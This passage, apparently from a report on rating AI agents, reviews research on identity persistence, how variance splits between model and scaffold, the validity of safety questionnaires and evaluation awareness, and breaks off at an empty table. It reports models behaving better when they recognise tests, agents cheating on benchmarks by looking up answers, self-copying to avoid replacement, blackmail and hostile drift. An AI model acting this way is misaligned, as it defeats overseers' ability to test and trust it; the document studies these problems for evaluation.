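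The notes are the best reason to keep records by name. They belong to Ada rather than to the model or the product, and they can change conduct, as harmful memories did in Workerville. Wilson and colleagues also cite Park and colleagues' simulated town of 25 agents, where rumours and relationships arose mainly from memory and reflection rather than from the agents' initial descriptions. Two customers could install the same product with the same identity file and have quite different agents after six months.

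Whether Ada's past behavior predicts its future behavior depends on how much stays the same when its underlying components change. Researchers have begun to develop tests for this.

### Measuring whether an identity persists

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, define an agent's identity as whatever stays nearly constant about it. If a₁, a₂ and so on are its attributes, such as its role or goals, and d measures how different two descriptions are, then

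identity = { aᵢ : d(aᵢ at time t, aᵢ at time t′) ≤ ε for every t and t′ }

The identity is thus the set of attributes that never move by more than a small amount ε during the period. A longer period can only make the set smaller. Perrier and Bennett propose five scores:

- **Identifiability:** start many copies from the same prompt, ask each who it is, and find the share that give the expected answer.
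- **Continuity:** ask about things from earlier in the session, such as an ID number, and count the correct answers.
- **Consistency:** ask the same question in different words and find the share of pairs of answers that agree.
- **Persistence:** compare the agent's descriptions of itself and its goals from one session to the next.
- **Recovery:** push the agent out of character, correct it, and measure how far it returns.

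For recovery, the score after k corrections is roughly

R_k = 1 − (remaining distance from the original) / (distance after the disturbance)

If a misleading prompt moves the agent's self-description by 0.4, and it is still 0.1 from where it started after two corrections, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75.

The persistence score divides the change between sessions by the largest change seen in the same agent. An agent that alters a few words each time can therefore score nearly the same as one that becomes a different character each time, if their changes follow the same pattern. This flaw matters for ratings because a buyer comparing two agents needs to know how large the changes are.

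Perrier and Bennett illustrated the scores in five experiments with GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old. Identifiability was 0 in all five because the agent didn't state its name and role in the required form, though Perrier and Bennett note that a looser match might raise the score. The other scores were a mix of 0s and 1s. The scores were only weakly linked to performance, since the agent could plan well while failing to identify itself. The same model also wrote the agent's profile and scored the results, so the experiments are better treated as worked examples than as findings about agents in general.

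*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) tests whether an agent is faithful to a written identity. This "identity contract" has six parts: core properties (including the name), origins and relationships, mission, values and their order of priority, habits of working, and rules about who may change the contract. The paper distinguishes between recalling these facts, combining them into a self-description, and acting on them in a new situation. For example, an agent might state that it puts honesty before speed but then choose speed when the two conflict.

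The PAI-Bench benchmark installs each of 16 invented identities in a fresh copy of the agent and asks it 32 questions, each in a new conversation. The agent cannot access the expected answers. Testing three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, produced 1,536 responses.

The clearest result concerns one fact in the contract, the name of the agent's "direct parent" (the identity that came before it). The agents gave this name in all 48 cases when asked for it directly, but in only 1 of 48 when asked to describe in four sentences who they were, where they came from, what they were for and how they addressed their collaborator. In a follow-up with eight identities, asking for each fact explicitly raised the number of descriptions that included the agent's name, its parent and the collaborator's form of address from none to seven.

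Leaving out the parent isn't obviously a failure, because "where you come from" doesn't clearly include it. A more informative follow-up changed only the surrounding software's label for itself in the startup text, which raised the share of self-descriptions containing the agent's full name from one in eight to seven in eight. The agents had apparently been introducing themselves by the software's label, so the identity test also partly tested the software.

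The scores for acting on the identity are more relevant to a track record. The table averages the scores that GPT-6 Astra gave for the eight identities Zhao and Zhao invented without drawing on real people.

| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the identity | 76% | 71% | 78% |
| Acting in line with it | 56% | 57% | 80% |
| Handling changes to it | 85% | 62% | 89% |

The three models recalled the same identities about equally well, but Sol acted in line with them much more often. If Ada's owner switched from Sol to Terra, the agent would probably still recall its name and values but act on those values less reliably. An assessor who only asked Ada about itself would miss most of the change.

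Zhao and Zhao compared separate installations and didn't test such a switch, though they list a test before and after a real move as future work. Their grades also depend on the judge. Claude Opus 5 scored the same answers 12.5 points lower on average than Astra did, and the two gave exactly the same grade only 48% of the time. An agent could therefore pass a fixed threshold with one judge and fail it with the other.

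A high score also shows only that the agent is faithful to its contract, as Zhao and Zhao acknowledge. An agent that faithfully played the psychopath from *Persona Non Grata* would score high on fidelity and low on safety, so a rating of persistence can't replace a rating of conduct.

### Is identity just one more setting?

A sceptic can reply that an assigned identity is text the model reads, like the operator's instructions. The two even overlap in OpenClaw's default files. On this view, identity is just one more setting to record, and the character that matters most is the one the developer trained into the model.

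*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the idea of a built-in character. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity as they answered. They averaged the activity for each role to get one point per role, then found the directions along which the points differed most. In all three models, the main direction had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end, and reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' default activity, with no role assigned, lay almost at the consultant end. Lu and colleagues call the line from the average role to this default the Assistant Axis.

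So a model tested without an assigned identity still has the default identity it came with. This fits the evidence from long conversations, in which models returned to their default, and did so faster when users gave them tasks. Lu and colleagues found that bounded tasks such as coding kept models close to the default.

Lu and colleagues also conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character. Conversations with emotionally distressed users, or about the model's own nature, drew models away from that character and sometimes led to harmful answers. In one, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's internal activity within a normal range along the axis reduced such behaviour. Because the default character isn't firmly fixed, an assigned identity has more room to affect behaviour.

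Identity can matter even though it is text. Instructions are also text, and they had a large effect on Ministral's rate of blackmail. The sceptic is right that identity works through the model, and the studies of personas show that its effect varies from one model to another, which is a reason to report the two together. A rater could treat the identity file as part of the agent and hold it constant along with the model, scaffold and instructions. This would account for identity's effect on behaviour without making identity a separate thing to rate.

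### When the name stays and the agent changes

A harder objection to keeping the record by name is that a name can keep a good reputation after everything behind it has changed. Suppose Ada misfiled 2% of invoices over 1,000 jobs, and its owner then switched to a cheaper model that misfiles 20%. After another 100 jobs, the record would show 20 + 20 = 40 errors in 1,100 jobs, or 3.6%. Anyone relying on it would expect less than a fifth of the errors that Ada now makes.

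Zhao and Zhao cite work by Hu, Rong and Van Kleek that questions whether an agent made of replaceable modules can support a lasting reputation. An operator could also easily rename an agent to escape a bad record, or give a new one the name and identity file of an agent with a good record. The file itself may change, since OpenClaw lets agents rewrite it. Wilson and colleagues blocked such rewriting in their experiment, citing a case reported by Shambaugh in which an agent's personality drifted and it became hostile.

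In the Moltbook experiment, agents with the same assigned identity behaved differently when they ran on different models. The control and the four agents with other models all used the default SOUL.md, yet their average message length ranged from 92 to 216 words, and two of them stayed in a single community while the control joined eight. The default file is fairly general, so a more detailed one might have made their behavior more similar. But the conscientious cooperator had a specific character, and its share of unsafe responses still ranged from 4% to 12% across models.

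Defenders can answer that people and companies also change and still have reputations. A restaurant keeps its name when it hires a new chef, and its old reviews are still somewhat useful because the owner, recipes and suppliers may be the same. But diners want to know when the chef changed. Ada's record could likewise be divided at each change of model, scaffold or identity file, showing an error rate of 2% on 1,000 jobs before the switch and 20% on 100 jobs after it. The record would then no longer be misleading, but each error rate would belong to a configuration, and the name would only show which configurations form one history.

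That history is still useful because Ada's notes carry over from one period to the next, and an error in them may too. The owner can test whether Ada's good record carries over by running the same jobs before and after switching models. With 50 old invoices, the original model would misfile about one and the cheaper model about ten.

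## How much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the scaffold

When Ada's owner reruns 50 old invoices with a new model, she learns what one replacement does to one agent. A buyer or regulator usually wants to know how much of the difference in scores between agents is associated with their models and how much with their scaffolds. If nearly all of it were associated with the model, a rating of the model would describe most agents well enough. Individual comparisons can't settle this, because some show large gaps between scaffolds and others show almost none. Answering the question requires a method for dividing up the variation in a whole set of results.

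### Signal and noise

One such method is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. Suppose pupils write essays on several topics, and several examiners mark them. The pupils are the object of measurement, the things the scores are supposed to tell apart. The topics and examiners are facets, conditions of the test that could have been different.

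A strict examiner who takes five marks off everyone doesn't change the order of the pupils. An examiner who happens to like one pupil's style does, and so does a topic that one pupil already knows well. The signal is the part of the difference between pupils that would remain with other topics and other examiners. The noise is everything else that could change their order. Reliability is the signal's share of the two:

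reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Reliability runs from 0 to 1. A value of 0.8 means that if a second set of examiners marked the same pupils on new topics, the two sets of marks would correlate at about 0.8.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply this to AI agents. The object of measurement can be the model, which they count separately at each reasoning setting, or the "system", meaning a model together with its scaffold. When the object is the model, and each model attempts t tasks in each of s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking on one benchmark is

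R_model = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_e/(t × s))

V_M is the variance between the models' overall performances. V_MT measures how much the models differ in which tasks they do well on, and V_MS measures how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them. V_e is the remaining variance, including chance. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by t, and adding scaffolds shrinks the terms divided by s. The formula leaves out how good each scaffold is in general, because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their ranking.

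When the object is the system, the formula becomes

R_system = (V_M + V_S + V_MS) / (V_M + V_S + V_MS + (V_MT + V_ST + V_e)/t)

Here V_S is the variance between scaffolds, and V_ST measures how far particular scaffolds suit particular tasks. V_MS is noise in the first formula and signal in the second. A company that runs Claude in OpenClaw benefits if Claude does unusually well there, so it wants the test to count that advantage. Counting it would mislead someone ranking models for use in any scaffold, because the advantage may disappear in a different one.

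### A worked example

Hardy and colleagues measure variance on the log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds that an agent passes a task. On this scale, the leftover variance V_e is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29. Suppose, as an invented example, that V_M is 1, V_MS is 0.5 and V_MT is 1. With 50 tasks and 2 scaffolds,

R_model = 1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/2 + 3.29/100) = 1/1.303 ≈ 0.77

Most of the noise comes from the 0.5/2, which more tasks can't reduce. The table compares some ways of changing the test.

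| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability for ranking models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.86 |

Using four scaffolds and half as many tasks works better than using the original two scaffolds with infinitely many tasks, and it takes no more runs than the original test. But the number of runs doesn't include the work of setting up the extra scaffolds.

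The same test already ranks systems well. If V_S is 0.3 and V_ST is 1, R_system is 1.8 / (1.8 + 5.29/50), or about 0.94. The runs are identical, and the result differs only because of what is being ranked.

### What the leaderboards can rank

Most of Hardy and colleagues' data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built to make agents comparable and describe in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026). Only two of its nine benchmarks already had results from the same scaffold for at least four of the models the team was interested in. The team's initial 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000. Most benchmarks came with a specialised scaffold, and the team also wrote a general-purpose one.

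The version that Hardy and colleagues analysed has 29,923 rollouts, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. To the nine benchmarks on the leaderboard, they added 13 from Harbor Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks. Harbor Index has only a few tasks from each benchmark, so the reliabilities below for individual benchmarks cover only the leaderboard's nine.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks | Systems |
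|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Software repairs | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | Competition programming | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
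| GAIA | Questions needing research and tools | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | Errands on the web | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

Every benchmark ranks systems reliably (0.935 to 0.994). Reliability for ranking models ranges from 0.148 to 0.841, and unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise it by at most 0.097. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks, and adding more would barely improve how reliably it ranks models. Someone choosing between the systems on its leaderboard can still rely on their order, at least for similar tasks.

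Hardy and colleagues also estimate how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. This "inter-scaffold reliability" ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These values are very close to the table's values for models, which is what the formulas give when s is 1. The table therefore probably describes testing in a single scaffold, and averaging over several should give more reliable model ratings.

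When Hardy and colleagues pooled the nine benchmarks, they couldn't tell whether overall performance varied more with the model or the scaffold; the probability was about 50% either way. But they put the probability at 84% that success on particular tasks varied more with the scaffold. A scaffold may thus change which tasks an agent solves while leaving its total score about the same.

The estimates for single benchmarks are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. No benchmark has more than three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. On USACO, 13 models make up 14 systems, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two models did. With so little overlap, separating the effects of models from those of scaffolds depends heavily on the statistical assumptions. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability on Online-Mind2Web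 runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

The largest gain from unlimited tasks, 0.097, is on τ-bench Airline. Kapoor and colleagues had excluded one of that benchmark's scaffolds because leaked data invalidated its results, and Hardy and colleagues list a scaffold of the same name among the three they used. Unless someone had repaired the scaffold by then, the figures for that benchmark are less reliable than the others.

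Reliability also depends on which models are compared. A benchmark with low reliability among today's leading models may still separate a leading model from a much weaker one.

### Better ways to spend a testing budget

Hardy and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants a general ranking of models use several benchmarks and fewer tasks from each. They project that, with the same total number of tasks, reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. Running all nine in full costs more than $47,000. A more balanced allocation of tasks would be about as reliable for $19,000, and 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144.

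Removing CORE-Bench Hard hurt the pooled ranking more than removing any other benchmark, mostly because its specialised scaffold separated the models so well, so variety isn't enough by itself. The pooled estimates of model ability also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than simple average scores did. But each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and the advantage in any one of them could be due to chance.

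Scores may be unreliable even when the ranking is reliable. This matters if a company or regulator sets a threshold, such as requiring an agent to pass 80% of tasks. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by ten points doesn't change the ranking, but it could push all of them below the threshold. So for absolute scores, task difficulty and scaffold quality count as noise too. In the invented example with 50 tasks and 2 scaffolds, adding a task variance of 6 and the scaffold variance of 0.3 lowers reliability from 0.77 to 0.63. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard's data don't support reliable absolute scores for models on any of the nine benchmarks.

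### Studies in which the scaffold hardly matters

Other research seems to support rating the model. In IBM's Exgentic study, Bandel and colleagues ran five agent architectures with five models on six benchmarks, without adapting any architecture to a particular benchmark. *The Scaffolding Myth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that the model explained 28.2% of the variance in performance in that study and the architecture 0.6%. These figures are second-hand and need checking against the study itself. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, gives no percentages but agrees that the model explained more of the overall variation among the closed-source models. He adds that the architecture still mattered for any given model.

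In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) report a similar imbalance. They built Corral, a set of simulated scientific tasks in eight fields, such as working out a circuit from measurements or identifying the ions in a solution. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds, with more than 25,000 runs in total. According to the abstract, the model accounted for 41.4% of explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%.

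The 41.4% is the share for "reasoning ability", which the researchers estimated from separate quiz questions for each model in each field. It therefore includes the effect of some models being better at some sciences than at others, but excludes the models' knowledge, which was estimated separately. The breadth of the task accounted for another 30.1%. All these percentages are shares of only the variance that the statistical model could explain.

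Corral also contains evidence that what the software feeds a model can affect its performance. In one experiment, researchers put steps from an earlier successful run into the agent's conversation before it started. One or two steps raised the agent above its normal score in routine tasks, but only nearly complete solutions helped in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. Ríos-García and colleagues treat this as an extreme form of scaffolding that mostly fails on the hardest problems. The experiment also shows that the 1.5% figure applies to two particular scaffolds and is not an upper limit on what any scaffold could do.

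*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. But the equation behind that result gives each model one fixed effect and each scaffold another, with no term for how well a particular model and scaffold work together, so it can't detect a model that does well in one scaffold and badly in another.

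### How both kinds of result can be true

The percentages from these studies aren't directly comparable. In a separate breakdown of Hardy and colleagues' data, models account for only about 3% of the total variance and scaffolds for 2%, because the total includes the difficulty of individual tasks (33%), differences between benchmarks (26%) and leftover variation (24%). A study that first averages over tasks would remove much of this other variation, giving both models and scaffolds a larger share. The ratio of the model share to the scaffold share is more informative, and it is about 47 to 1 in the figures reported for Exgentic, 28 to 1 in Corral and less than 2 to 1 on the leaderboard. The studies therefore disagree about the scaffold's overall effect, and the choice of models and scaffolds could explain much of the disagreement.

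An invented example shows how a study can find no overall scaffold effect even when the best model depends on the scaffold. Each figure is the percentage of tasks solved.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model C | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The squared distances of the six scores from 50 add up to 2,800. Differences between the models' averages account for 2,700 of this, or 96%. The scaffolds have equal averages, so they account for none of it. The other 4% is the interaction, the part that depends on the combination of model and scaffold. Because of this interaction, a buyer choosing between A and B needs to know which scaffold it will use, even though it would be accurate to report "model 96%, scaffold 0%".

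The 96% also depends on including C, a model no buyer would choose. Without C, the models' averages are equal, so their share falls to zero and all the variation is in the interaction. Corral may also include a model like C, because its strongest and weakest models were more than five standard units apart in estimated reasoning ability on the ion-identification task.

Some researchers therefore report the interaction explicitly. *MedicalHarness* (2026), an evaluation of agents on medical tasks, adds it to the scaffold's share. In the invented example, that share would be 4% with C included and 100% without it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes treating a ranking as a fact about models only if the interaction is small compared with the variation between models. With C included, the example would pass that test even though A and B swap places. The same paper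 also recommends counting how many pairs of models change order between scaffolds. Here the count is one pair out of three, so the buyer would know that the ranking depends partly on the scaffold.

A scaffold can also have a large effect on scores without changing how models rank. If every model scored 20 points higher in scaffold 2 than in scaffold 1, the scaffold would account for a substantial share of the variance, but the ranking would be the same in both. The size of a scaffold's effect on average scores therefore doesn't establish whether a ranking will carry over to other scaffolds.

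These studies also differ in how varied their scaffolds are. Corral compares ReAct, a simple loop, with a similar loop that uses structured tool requests. According to *The Scaffolding Myth*, Exgentic's five scaffolds include ReAct and a shortened version of it, and the others are also general-purpose. The leaderboard usually compares a generalist scaffold with one made for the benchmark, such as SWE-Agent, which has its own commands for editing code. Swapping one plain loop for another unsurprisingly changes little. An operator choosing between general-purpose scaffolds can reasonably give more weight to the Exgentic result, while one considering a specialised product should give more to the leaderboard.

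### Do stronger models depend less on their scaffolds?

The problem could disappear by itself if scaffold effects shrink as models improve. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested a preregistered prediction that they do. He ran five models in three scaffolds on the two easier levels of GAIA, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was ReAct, the second had the model plan, carry out and review the work in three separate roles, and the third had it write a complete plan and then follow it. The table gives the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models.

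| Model | Level 1 gap, points | Level 2 gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Among the Claude models, the prediction holds on Level 1, where the gap shrinks steadily from the smallest model to the largest. It fails on Level 2, where Opus has the largest gap of all, scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% in the three-role scaffold. GPT-5.5, from another company, hardly depended on its scaffold at either level. Starace concludes that the benefit from the three-role scaffold depends more on the model's family than on how capable the model is.

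Opus already got 83% of the Level 1 questions right in ReAct, so it probably had less room to improve there, as did GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on the repaired coding benchmark. If so, scaffold effects shrink as tasks become easy for a model, and testers will keep finding them as long as they keep writing harder benchmarks.

The size of Opus's gap is less certain, because it falls from 28 points to 14 if the runs that hit the software fault count as wrong answers. The ReAct scaffold also came with different tools, including a full web browser in place of a search tool, so the comparison doesn't show whether the roles or the tools made the difference. Tools are part of the scaffold, so this uncertainty affects the explanation for the gap more than its size. The smallest gaps in the table may be mostly chance, because the best of three scores is always at least as high as the worst.

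Whether scaffolds seem to matter less for stronger models can depend on the scoring rule. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a larger comparison, ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. On one measure of success, stronger models varied much less between scaffolds, with a correlation of −0.73 between a model's average score and its variation. On another measure, the correlation was +0.16, which is close to no relation.

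Small changes to a scaffold can still help a recent model. Rodionov tested an agent based on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. He changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it had difficulty, and a script then prompted it to continue. Average scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. The effects on command-line tasks were small and mixed.

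A scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3 did better still, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the agent a more organised way of working, but no extra rules or solutions. For example, one script automatically restarted lost games, which the agent already knew how to do. Adding only that script to the general agent closed between 34% and 60% of the gap. The improved agents also used more computation, and Rodionov's experiments can't separate the benefit of that from the benefit of better organisation.

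### Task success is not conduct

All these variance shares concern whether an agent completes its task, so they can't be applied to propensities such as leaking data or deceiving a supervisor. When Kapoor and colleagues examined the leaderboard's logs, they found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online and others that had paid for flights with the wrong credit card. Looking up answers can raise a success score, so a breakdown of those scores would count this cheating as ability.

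*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies generalizability theory to results from five models, four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks. The estimated reliability of a combined safety ranking is 0.251, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so five models are too few to tell whether the ranking is worthless or very good. About 59% of the random variation came from models doing relatively well on some safety benchmarks and badly on others. If that estimate is roughly right, adding more kinds of safety test would improve the ranking more than adding scaffolds.

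The larger studies of behaviour don't fill this gap. AISI's regression compared features of the prompt and setting, and the Moltbook experiment measured style, with only one agent per condition. Nobody can say how much misconduct comes from the model until someone tests the conduct of many models in many scaffolds.

Even a precise split between model and scaffold would describe only how agents differ. In Corral, agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of runs, according to annotations by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the structure of their reasoning was similar in all three models. A fault that all agents have equally adds nothing to the variance, so it would not show up in either share. It would not affect a ranking of the agents either, so detecting it requires measuring its absolute rate.

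## Whether a rating predicts behaviour outside the test

A very reliable ranking can still mislead. If every agent behaves better in tests than at work, the results of a second round of testing will match the first, and both will overstate how well the agents behave at work. Such a test lacks construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what its designers want to measure. For example, a questionnaire on extraversion has construct validity if the people who score high on it are outgoing.

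*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of benchmarks for language models, divides construct validity into parts. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing. It has discriminant validity if its results don't simply follow those of tests of something else. A safety score that rose and fell with coding skill would lack discriminant validity. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), these two kinds were the core of the original 1955 account by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Predictive validity, which is whether a score forecasts later performance, matters most for ratings.

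### What a questionnaire can show about an agent

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a common kind of safety test lacks construct validity for agents. In these tests, a model reads a short description of a hypothetical situation, then judges the actions in it or says what it would do. In one example, the model is a babysitter and can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that such answers may show how well a model predicts people's moral judgements, but they object to using the answers to infer how an agent would behave in deployment.

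That inference needs two assumptions. "Scaffold-generalization" means that a model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold. "Situation-generalization" means that its behaviour in one real situation carries over to the others that matter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first, which they consider neglected, and name four differences that could make it fail.

| | Model answering a questionnaire | Agent at work |
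|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A short text that states the relevant facts | Long, mixed material from which the agent must infer them |
| Outputs | Usually a choice among given options | Tool calls that it can combine into many actions |
| Interactions | Usually one reply | Many steps, with feedback after each |
| Internal processing | No memory or planning aids | Prompts for planning, stored notes, retrieved data |

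Their main example is a model that learns it is about to be replaced. The questionnaire version tells the model that it has access to the company's files and could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent in the same position might receive a fire safety policy, a folder of deployment files, chat messages about lunch and a cheerful email announcing tomorrow's upgrade. Nobody tells the agent that it faces a moral choice, and it would have to think of copying itself on its own.

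The cited evidence varies in how directly it supports the argument. The evidence on inputs is that models often change their answers when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. If a model gives two different answers about what it would do in the same situation, at least one is a wrong prediction. The evidence on interactions is that some methods of talking a model out of its safety training work best over a long conversation, which a single question can't reproduce.

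Much of the evidence about outputs and internal processing concerns skill. One model with access to tools answered 27% of questions about dates correctly, compared with at most 4% for similar models without tools. A simple scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. But such gains don't imply that a model also becomes more willing to do things like copy itself.

Studies of behaviour are more relevant here than questionnaires. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents, and Kumar and colleagues found the same for agents that use a web browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard safety training, after which it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. This result also weakens the argument that developers can correct a disposition once, in training,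 for every product. Most such training rewards one short reply over another, so it resembles the questionnaires more than it resembles agentic tasks.

A model's answers could still predict its conduct if the model reacted to a description exactly as it would to the real thing, or if it could forecast its own behaviour and report the forecast honestly. Models have some self-knowledge. After fine-tuning, they can predict simple features of their own replies, such as the second character, better than other models can predict them. Forecasting a long series of actions in an unfamiliar scaffold is much harder, and little in their training rewards it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak link between the values that models claimed on a standard questionnaire and the choices they made in written scenarios. Both tests used only text, so the mismatch appeared even without a scaffold. Human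 participants showed the same weak link.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that scaffold-generalization is an open empirical question. They also think questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat. Their case justifies putting the burden of proof on anyone who rates agents from questionnaires, but it doesn't show that the answers are uninformative. For example, an answer that endangered the child would still be a reason to examine the model more closely.

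They recommend testing agents in realistic settings and suggest a way to check the tests themselves. Researchers can train a "model organism", a model with a known bad tendency, and see whether the test detects that tendency across several scaffolds and situations. A test that misses the tendency doesn't measure it. The check is weaker for a model that suppresses the tendency whenever it detects a test.

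### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can distort the rating of every unit in the same way, because all ratings are based on tests. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of the runs it thinks are tests and 10% of those it thinks are real work. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8% of them. If it mistakes 5% of its real jobs for tests, it will misbehave in 9.6% of its real jobs. More rollouts would only measure the 2.8% more precisely, and averaging over more scaffolds or identities wouldn't help either. A rating of the agent in its environment would be just as wrong if the agent could tell the copy of the office from the real one.

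Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether somebody had a genuine need for the output. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

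These scores measure what a model can notice when asked directly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, assuming that it answers honestly. The scores also depend on the conversations used. Every model judged real conversations written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by other models, and which model wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in the judgements.

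Another method is to count how often models mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Anthropic reported that this rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that in its tests the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

A model may recognise a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found an internal signal that separates test prompts from real ones in each of six open models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that it was aware of being tested, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers contained one. An evaluator who deletes the runs in which a model mentions a test would therefore probably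 keep many in which it had recognised one.

Researchers disagree about why models can tell when they are being tested. Chaudhary and colleagues found that this ability grows with a model's size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, attributes it mainly to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. If the second view is right, choosing a smaller model wouldn't avoid the problem.

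Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is less settled, and it matters more. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers. The bias fell greatly in almost all the models tested when each prompt began with a note saying it was part of an evaluation designed to test behaviour. The note may have worked partly as a request to be careful, so a model that works out for itself that it is being tested might react less. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

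The direction of the error is also uncertain. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks the consequences aren't real. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), a model's compliance depended partly on whether it took a prompt for a test of its capabilities or of its safety. A rater therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

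### Forecasts checked against ChatGPT conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) directly compared OpenAI models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations from before a new model's release, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving the user about tools. The researchers used the results to forecast the new model's behaviour, then ran the same checks on real conversations after its release to see whether the forecasts were right. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and for GPT-5.4 the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

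They compared this simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The table covers five of the nine kinds of content that both methods tested, and each figure shows the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

| Content | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Simulation, per 100,000 replies | Challenging Prompts, unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
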